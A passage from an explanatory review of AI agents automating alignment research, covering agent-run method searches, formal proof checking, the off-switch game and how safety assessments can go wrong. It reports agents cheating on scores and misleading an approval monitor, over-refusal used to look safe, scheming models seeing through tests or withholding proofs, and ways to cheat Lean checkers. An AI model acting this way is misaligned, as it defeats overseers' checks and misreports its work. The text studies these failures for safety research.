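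The comparison is therefore mainly between tested and untested ideas. It provides little evidence about whether agents have better ideas than people, or what people could do with the same number of experiments. Chen and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

Starting with a human idea didn't help the agents either. Results were similar across 30 runs that began with a human proposal and 30 that didn't. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but that variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This differs from what Wen and colleagues found with vague suggestions. The newer agents may have needed less help getting started because they had a literature survey to draw on.

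### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had a model read the full records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

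The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the reviewer that confirmed the cases, and it may have missed the same things in both roles. The review also works best when an agent writes down what it is doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about the current model for this reason, but says the same may not be true of future models.

The 2.4% figure also doesn't apply to research agents in general. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports score-gaming on 32% to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent, when agents had to write fast low-level code for GPUs. The two studies define cheating differently, but tasks and safeguards clearly have a large effect on how often agents cheat.

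A method can also raise a safety score in an unwanted way without breaking a rule. In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version got 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. The researchers had expected this, because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. The checks would miss a side effect that nobody had thought to check for.

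### Research without a score

In A3 and the two studies that followed, the agents had a score to raise, experiments that ran quickly, and a scorer they couldn't edit. Training a model took less than two hours in the weak-to-strong study and about 30 minutes in Chen and colleagues' main runs, so an agent could fail many times and learn from each failure within the day.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents without such a score. Each agent received the main research question from one of two unpublished papers and wrote its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data a model receives has changed from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPUs for experiments.

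The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on the second question ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, settled on arguing that no such detector could work.

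More time would probably not have helped, since both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment. The agents' reviewer may have rejected everything regardless of quality, so its verdicts alone don't prove that it could recognise good research.

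The agents did not invent or hide results to get a better review. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, although that agent ran out of money after two days instead of leaving it unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, but they used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that found the training methods for Chen and colleagues. The contrast between the two studies therefore comes from the tasks and set-ups rather than from a weaker model.

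| Study | Score to raise | Length of the search | Compared with | Level used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues (A3) | Failure rate, with limits on side effects | 10 rounds of questions, 30 training runs | Fixed mixes; generating and filtering once | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | PGR | 800 agent-hours over five days | Methods that people tuned for seven days | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of the safety gap closed | Up to 48 hours with five agents | Human proposals without testing | 3 |
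| Kirgis and colleagues | None | Six days | The standard of a leading conference | 3 |

### One long run or many short searches

None of these studies compared a long-running agent with a well-designed bounded search that had the same number of experiments. The best evidence that adaptation matters comes from the weak-to-strong study, where agents that reacted to results did much better than a list of ideas written in advance. A3's advantage over generating data once also supports this. Both results suggest that the next experiment should depend on earlier results, which requires level 2, but not that one agent has to run the whole project.

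Chen and colleagues' set-up was already close to a series of short searches. Each round began a new session, and the agent knew about earlier rounds only from its notes, the shared forum and the leaderboard. The order of steps was also mostly fixed. This weakens the earlier study's case against fixed workflows, at least for newer models. A script could run the same loop by giving a model the notes and the leaderboard, asking for one new method, testing it and recording the score.

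The later part of a long search may also add little. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different places on the leaderboard. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner improved on the untrained model by 6.6 points and the middle method by 6.2. These results are tentative because they tested only four methods for each of the two failures. In a week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the best version appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it.

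Much of what agents do in such searches is routine. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, with 12 hours for each. Changing hyperparameters was the most common kind of improvement for all three agents whose changes the paper categorizes, and made up 56% of Claude Opus 4.6's improvements. A script can do this once someone has chosen which settings to vary. Other improvements, such as replacing one type of model with another, are harder to list in advance.

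People could also choose the experiments themselves. At 20 minutes per decision, choosing all 1,601 methods in the August study would take about 534 hours, or 13 working weeks, even if a model wrote all the code. A small team could do this slowly, and could skip many of the weaker variations. Level 2 is probably enough for training methods with a trustworthy score, and the main reason to go further is speed. For questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set, a person who reads the results every day and can tell the agent to start again would address the observed failures more directly than a longer run.

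## Theorems and the mathematical theory of agents

Experiments on current models can't settle how future systems will behave, so some alignment researchers look for results that hold for a whole class of systems. In this field, called agent foundations, they try to describe mathematically what goal-directed systems are, how they reason and when they are safe. If the description is precise enough, they can prove theorems about every system that fits it.

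Much of this work builds on the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem from the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose the agent's preferences meet a few conditions, one of which is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Then we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

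### When an AI allows itself to be switched off

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, applies this idea to shutdown. Imagine an AI that is about to delete a folder of old research data. It chooses whatever has the highest expected value for its user, but it is unsure whether the user still needs the folder. There is a 60% chance that deleting it is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. The AI has three options:

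- It can delete the folder at once, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4$ on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait, so that the user can switch it off. If the user stops only the harmful deletion, this is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

Waiting is best here, and it is never worse than the other two options, whatever the numbers. If $U$ is the value of the action to the user, then

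$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of $U$.

The theorem assumes that the user never makes a mistake. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 8e$, so the AI does better by deleting the folder without asking once $e$ is above 25%. Waiting also gains the AI nothing if it is certain that deletion is worth 10, and leaves it worse off if the user ever makes a mistake.

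A result like this takes four steps:

| Step | In the shutdown example | How people can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the concept | Willingness to be switched off | By arguing about whether this is what matters for safety |
| Write the definition | Waiting has the highest expected value for the AI | By looking for cases where the definition and the concept come apart |
| State the theorem | Waiting is never worse if the user makes no mistakes | By comparing the conditions with real users and real systems |
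| Prove it | The argument about averages | Mechanically |

### How a proof checker works

A program can do the mechanical check if someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. The most prominent such language in recent AI work is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and many reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. As *AIProver* (2026) explains, Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that everything in it has the right type.

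The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a valid proof from a scheming AI is still valid. But the prover can attack the software around the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists several ways to do this. A submission could assume the result as a new axiom, change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, or run code during checking that alters the verdict. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a checker that Lean's developers built to withstand such cheating. It isolates the submission, compares its theorem and definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

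This is much stronger protection than the weak-to-strong study had, where agents could raise their scores by extracting labels from the scorer instead of solving the problem. The prover's motives still matter because, for example, a scheming AI could withhold a proof it had found, and no checker would detect this.

### A valid theorem about nothing

A proof checker also can't show whether a theorem is worth proving. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that every agent meeting three conditions is safe to shut down. Let $F$, $I$ and $S$ be the agent's utilities for finishing its task, standing idle and being shut down.

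- **A:** $F > I$. The agent prefers finishing its task to standing idle, so it is useful.
- **B:** $S > F$. It prefers being shut down to finishing its task, so it doesn't resist.
- **C:** $I > S$. It prefers standing idle to being shut down, so it doesn't try to get people to switch it off.

No agent can meet all three conditions, although each sounds sensible and any two can hold together. A and C give $F > I > S$, while B requires $S > F$. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts a proof that every such agent is safe to shut down, and would also accept a proof that every such agent is impossible to shut down. Both theorems are true only because no such agent exists, just as the claim that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7 is true because there are no such primes.

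The contradiction is easy to see among three inequalities, but one would be harder to spot in a real theory, which may have dozens of definitions. An automated proof search may also find a hidden contradiction before it finds the intended argument, because the contradiction makes the proof short. One safeguard is to also require a proof that at least one agent meets all the conditions. Lean can check that proof too, and nobody could produce one for A, B and C. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that the original theorem is useful, since the only agents that meet the conditions might never do anything.

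A definition can also fail without containing a contradiction. If "safe to shut down" means that the AI never blocks the off switch, then an AI that persuades its user never to press the switch counts as safe. Carlsmith notes that formal alignment work is meant to contribute largely by formalising intuitive ideas, which means capturing them in exact terms. Formal methods can't show whether a definition captures the intuitive idea, so he classes formalisation as conceptual research. His examples include attempts by Kenton and colleagues to define agency, and by Christiano and colleagues to define when a model can be defended against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

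The interpretation of a proof can go far beyond what was proved, as in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025). The paper presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, and defines alignment as a formal relation between an agent's preferences and human values. Lean can confirm what follows from that relation, but a proof of this kind can't establish that a language model's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, or what human values are.

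Small differences in wording can reverse a result. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a proof-search agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formal statements of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of the problems. One of the others used the word "density", which has several mathematical definitions. The agent disproved one part of that problem under one definition and proved it under another, and that part remains open under a third.

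### What AI could prove by late 2026

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that wrote proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a separate geometry program. Olympiad problems are written for school students and have known answers. By 2026, AI systems were solving research problems that had been open for decades. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

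A prover's search can be fairly simple. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a model writes a proof in Lean, and a reviewer agent checks successful attempts for cheating. More elaborate systems let the model plan its own work. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent a command line, algebra software, a to-do list, memory, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The agent worked without human guidance and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem.

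Five models attempted 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts.

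More attempts helped on some conjectures but not on others. Astra solved one in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and two others in only one of three attempts each. Its 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

The score was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

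### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

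OpenAI says most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained. It put much more effort into the solution it announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes a large swarm of agents and a reported cost of millions of dollars. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI used their ideas, which the company denies.

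Most of the October results still lack a machine-checked proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

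It is also unclear who chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because those questions are very specific or contradict what experts believed. The mathematicians suggest that the model posed these questions itself, which would put part of the work at level 4 on the autonomy scale. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this.

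### How much autonomy alignment theory needs

None of these results is about whether an AI is safe, and there is much less public evidence of AI contributing to alignment theory. The results do show what AI can do once someone has a precise statement to prove. Other mathematicians have described in detail how they divide the work with AI.

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is one example. Agents built on Claude and OpenAI models found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. The human author chose the questions, selected the results and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The formal proofs take as hypotheses some published results that nobody had formalised. If one of those results were false, any theorem that depended on it would be vacuous.

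In *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), humans compared the formal definitions and theorem statements with the intended mathematics before using AI to complete the proofs. This order suits alignment theory well because Lean can't catch a mistake in the definitions.

Proof search needs little autonomy in principle once the statement is fixed. A script can ask a model for a proof, run Lean, return any error message and repeat until the proof passes or the budget runs out. This is a fixed pipeline, which is level 1. Hard problems may need a model that decides for itself when to abandon an approach or prove a smaller result first, which is level 2. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that on another set of open conjectures, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. But the basic agent chose its own next step,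 so this doesn't show that a script would do as well.

The result of an agent's long proof search is fairly safe to trust because the checker examines it. That protection disappears if the same agent also chooses the concept and writes the definitions, since it could choose ones that make the theorem easy to prove. People can do these steps themselves and still get help from a bounded tool. For example, a researcher could give a model the definition of "safe to shut down" and ask for systems that satisfy it but are clearly dangerous. The AI that talks its user out of pressing the switch is such a system, and a person can see within minutes that it exposes a flaw in the definition. If the model finds no counterexample, the definition may still be wrong.

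## Conceptual critique and judging the evidence as a whole

People can judge several parts of alignment research only by thinking about them. These include choosing the right definition, deciding which dangers are worth studying, and assessing how much the evidence as a whole shows about a model's safety.

### Three ways to evaluate research

Carlsmith sorts research into three domains by how people evaluate it.

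| Domain | How people evaluate the work | Alignment work he puts there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number-go-up | They see whether a score improved | Lowering a model's measured rate of sycophancy or reward hacking |
| Normal science | They ask whether the experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the data and whether the maths is right | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways too |
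| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Describing threats, criticising plans that nobody can test yet, writing safety cases |

Scientists have a good record in the middle domain because experiments and formal methods expose their mistakes. Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is in an even better position than biology or physics, since researchers can inspect and alter a model directly and run experiments at computer speed.

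In conceptual research, people argue, reach a view, and never get to see the answer. Philosophers and political thinkers have disagreed about the same questions for centuries. Carlsmith gives an example from alignment, quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who says that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. If they couldn't decide between two honest humans, Yudkowsky expects them to do worse with AIs that may be lying.

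Carlsmith classifies work as conceptual based on how people can check it, not on the thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He worries that people won't be able to tell good conceptual work from bad, but he doesn't claim that AI is bad at it. He found the models of 2025 decent at philosophy, and notes that conceptual work might even be easier to automate because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

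### Criticism, concepts, steering and assessment

Suppose a company wants to let a new model run its servers, and a researcher argues that the model can't be scheming because it was honest in 10,000 tests. Another model could point out in a single reply that a scheming model might recognise the tests and behave well in them. The critic needs only the argument itself, and a reader can judge the objection within minutes. This kind of criticism is at level 0 on the autonomy scale.

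A model can propose a new concept in one reply too, but it takes longer to find out whether the concept is useful. For example, Carlsmith once defined scheming more narrowly than Bowkis and colleagues do, to cover only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that secretly promotes one company's products without seeking power is scheming under their definition but not under his. Researchers learn which definition works better as new cases come up, and they need to remember why they chose the definition they did.

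Steering a research programme means deciding which directions deserve more work and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. These decisions depend on what the team has tried, why those attempts failed, and what nobody has looked at. Good criticism isn't enough by itself. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested got plenty of it from AI reviewers and still didn't change course.

An overall safety assessment also requires reassessing the evidence over time, because a new result can change the value of old ones. If researchers discover that the model can tell tests from real use, the 10,000 honest answers become much weaker evidence.

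A person, rather than the AI, can keep track of the programme as a whole and ask a model for objections, rival concepts, or a list of assumptions that several studies share. The model can meet each request with a single answer. This stops working only when there is more research than a person can follow.

### How honest agents could produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when AI takes over more and more of this work. They describe a bootstrapping plan, in which each AI helps to make the next one safe:

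1. Researchers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and confirm that it isn't scheming.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1, which is more capable, and combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment.
3. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on.
4. People hand over more of the work each time, and give the agents the main responsibility once they outperform humans at every relevant task.

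The plan depends on keeping each step small enough for each agent to do the research that the next one requires. It also depends on every assessment in the chain being correct. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one mistake would be $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. An agent cleared by mistake could then sabotage the research on its successors.

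Bowkis and colleagues, however, focus on the case where none of the agents is scheming but everyone still becomes confident in a wrong answer. They set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would at least know that they had failed. False confidence could arise in two ways. In an output-level failure, an individual piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the assessment combines them badly.

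Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physics could afford the delay, but alignment research may not be able to. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot when AI does the research:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Where people judge badly, the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss.
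- **Alien mistakes.** Agents make errors that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The file name that reveals a test is a simple case.
- **More correlated research.** Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to go wrong together.
- **Research volume.** Agents can produce far more studies than people can, with more hidden connections between them, and reviewers may have to rush.
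- **Arguments that people can't evaluate.** A solution for very capable AI might rely on concepts that humans can't follow.

These are mostly arguments rather than measurements. Bowkis and colleagues do cite AI companies' figures on how agents handle impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Correlated errors even have one advantage, which is that once somebody finds a mistake in one copy's work, they know to look for it in all the others'.

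### Five tests that may count as one

Aggregation-level failures are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose people start with even odds that a model is scheming. A safe model always passes a certain kind of test, while a scheming model passes one time in ten, so each pass favours safety by 10 to 1. The model passes five tests. If the tests are independent, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{scheming})} = 1 \times 10^5 = 100{,}000$$

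The remaining risk is about 1 in 100,000. But if all five tests are disguised as real work in the same way, a scheming model that sees through one will see through them all, so the last four tests add no evidence. The odds are then 10 to 1 and the risk is 1 in 11, about 9,000 times higher, even though every test was reported accurately.

In practice, people won't know which of these cases they are in. Suppose they think there is only a 5% chance that the five tests repeat one another. The probability that a scheming model passes all five is then

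$$0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.005$$

and the risk is about 1 in 200. Running ten tests instead of five leaves it at about 1 in 200. Almost the whole estimate now comes from the 5%, which is somebody's judgement and which none of the tests measured.

In the paper's example, ten studies each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Real connections between studies can be more complicated. The studies in a group can depend on one another even when every pair is independent, and the connections can change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

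One response is to base the assessment on a few key studies, which makes the connections simpler. But if an agent picks the studies, people have to trust its choice. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. These networks help with the connections somebody has thought of, and a model can suggest more in a single answer, but neither guarantees that the list is complete.

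### Two remedies and their gaps

If human approval is an unreliable measure of quality on these tasks, developers can't train agents to do them well just by rewarding work that people like. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives.

One approach is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task, and they turned to related tasks because they had trouble judging it.

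The other is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. Many such methods split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers until they have narrowed the dispute to one step, which a person then judges. This suits a chain of deductions, where one broken step is enough to refute the conclusion, better than it suits a safety assessment. In a safety assessment, some of the smaller questions still call for difficult judgement, and the answers are probabilities that depend on one another. Existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them. In the example with five tests, a person could check each test separately, find nothing wrong, and still misjudge the overall risk.

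Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check, which would leave them much less to read. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the condensed version alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the condensed version's score. However, if the original studies share a mistake, a condensed version that scores well will probably contain it too.

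### Testing reasoning when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can test conceptual reasoning to some extent, because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about the quality of an argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on criteria such as how central the point it attacks is to the text, how strongly it weakens that point, and whether its claims are correct.

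One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A good critique identifies the "ought" in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts were also shown a bad critique, which placed the "ought" in the first premise even though that premise only reports what she believes. They gave it between 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and fluently explained why it was excellent.

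This was one of that model's largest errors, and its average results were much better. To measure how closely people agree, four to six raters scored 52 critiques separately and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Three large disagreements remained. The raters' first scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the person. GPT-5, the best model in the study, differed from it by 0.17. The comparison slightly favours the people, because their scores went into the final average.

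Cooper and colleagues also compared models with and without extra written reasoning before the answer. The reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by a small amount. They suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that the training doesn't carry over to this task. If so, this is a small example of the gap in the first remedy.

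Most of the same team, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked with Anthropic on a larger set of tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks into one score:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a text, which the researchers compare with expert ratings | 1,461 arguments | 60% |
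| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences, which should be consistent with one another | 567 hand-checked constraints | 20% |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions, for example when an agent faces copies of itself | 407 questions | 20% |

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal model would score only about 85. The other two benchmarks have a maximum of about 100, so the ceiling for the index is about $0.6 \times 85 + 0.4 \times 100 = 91$. On 10 August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expects models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

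Each benchmark tests only part of good judgement. ACCoRD checks that a model never rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. A model that gave every kind of scheming a probability of zero would pass that check but be dangerously wrong. The DTBench questions have definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right. LMCA comes closest to real conceptual research, but it relies largely on the judgement of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. If she and her colleagues share a blind spot, a model with the same blind spot gets a higher score.

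*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests whether nine models can defend their own reasoning about 200 dilemmas. Two AI judges scored the defences. About 18% of the scored defences failed, and two models produced two thirds of these failures. The judges largely agreed about which defences failed, though they may share blind spots.

Ratings like these can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning makes models better at evaluating conceptual arguments, and suggests using the method to build reward models. Training against these reward models could produce more useful critics, but it would also put optimisation pressure on the human raters' mistakes.

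All of these tests use short arguments that a model can judge or defend without further research. None of them measures whether an AI can direct a research programme or weigh a hundred connected studies. Bowkis and colleagues propose some tests that would come closer. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a finished project that it hasn't seen and see how well it continues the work. They could also ask it to predict groups of connected events, which would show whether it can combine evidence that isn't independent.

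### Is more autonomy what is missing?

A reliable way to check safety assessments makes far more difference than agent autonomy. If a company gives its agents more autonomy but has no better way to check their conclusions, the agents could run 50 tests where people ran five. In the example above, though, a 5% chance that the tests all repeat one another would still leave the risk at about 1 in 200. If the company has only bounded tools but can reliably check an assessment, a script could prompt a model repeatedly for assessments and keep those that pass, much as a script can search for a proof.

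The evidence on current agents fits this. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 METR risk report, which found that agents had much worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. The evidence for that strength is partly anecdotal. Since these systems were already agents, a lack of autonomy can't explain their poor judgement.

One way autonomy could help is if an agent noticed that all five tests use the same disguise and designed one that doesn't, for example by examining the model's internals. If this cut the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 2.5%, the risk would fall to about 1 in 400. But a person could also ask a model what the tests have in common and then order the same experiment. In either case, a person would have to judge whether the new test was independent.

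People can also check how an AI produced an answer instead of the answer itself. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove little. To trust an AI's conceptual work on these grounds, people need evidence about how it behaves on tasks they can check, and reason to think it behaves the same way on tasks they can't.

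Carlsmith also thinks that more of the work can be checked than it seems. He argues that a deep theory can still make testable predictions, as relativity did. This is his reply to people who say that aligning a superintelligence requires a deep theory of minds and values, which experiments could never provide. He also asks how much untestable theory engineers needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors. A theory that predicts nothing may also matter less. The theory behind the ten studies should predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried yet, and a bounded tool could test many of those predictions.

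But he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to include important work that nobody can test at the time, and in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* he repeats that alignment may need a lot of it. He is more optimistic about a nearer goal, an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building one may not require any major conceptual advance that people can't test, although its safety case would still be partly conceptual because someone has to combine the evidence.

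The most important prediction is that a model won't seize power when it has a real chance to, and nobody can test that safely. Carlsmith answers that people make such predictions all the time. Before handing a knife to a man he knows, he can be confident that the man won't stab him. But his confidence also depends on long experience of how people behave with knives. For a new kind of AI, the closest equivalent is the record of slightly weaker models, which is another reason for the bootstrapping plan to take small steps.

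## Does hard research force an AI to have goals of its own?

The bootstrapping plan, in which each AI helps to align the next, assumes that an AI can do hard alignment research without becoming dangerous. But Nate Soares thinks an AI good enough to advance the field will, by default, also seek resources and remove obstacles in ways nobody intended. If he is right, giving the AI less autonomy may not help much, because a model that only answers questions could have the same tendencies.

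Holden Karnofsky, who disagrees with Soares, gives a detailed account of Soares's view in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). It summarises a long argument the two had on Slack after Soares commented in late 2022 on drafts of Karnofsky's series about AI risk. Soares broadly endorsed the description of his position. He also later published some of his comments on the drafts as *Truth and Advantage* (2023).

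### Three claims about research

The two men agree that an AI is dangerous if it meets three conditions:

- It is powerful enough to disempower humanity if it aimed to.
- It aims at convergent instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Examples are gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.
- It doesn't reliably avoid obviously harmful acts, such as releasing a bioweapon, in the situations it will actually face.

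Avoiding such acts is a fairly modest requirement, since the AI doesn't have to fully share human values. But Karnofsky admits he can't write a simple rule for which acts count. For example, developing a poisonous chemical may be fine in one project and alarming in another.

They also agree on one way to produce a dangerous AI. If developers reward AIs for results on creative tasks that humans can't do, they push them towards instrumental subgoals. The AIs probably also learn to avoid harmful acts only when an overseer would catch them. Karnofsky thinks that gentler training might produce a useful researcher without this problem. Soares thinks this is unlikely, for three reasons:

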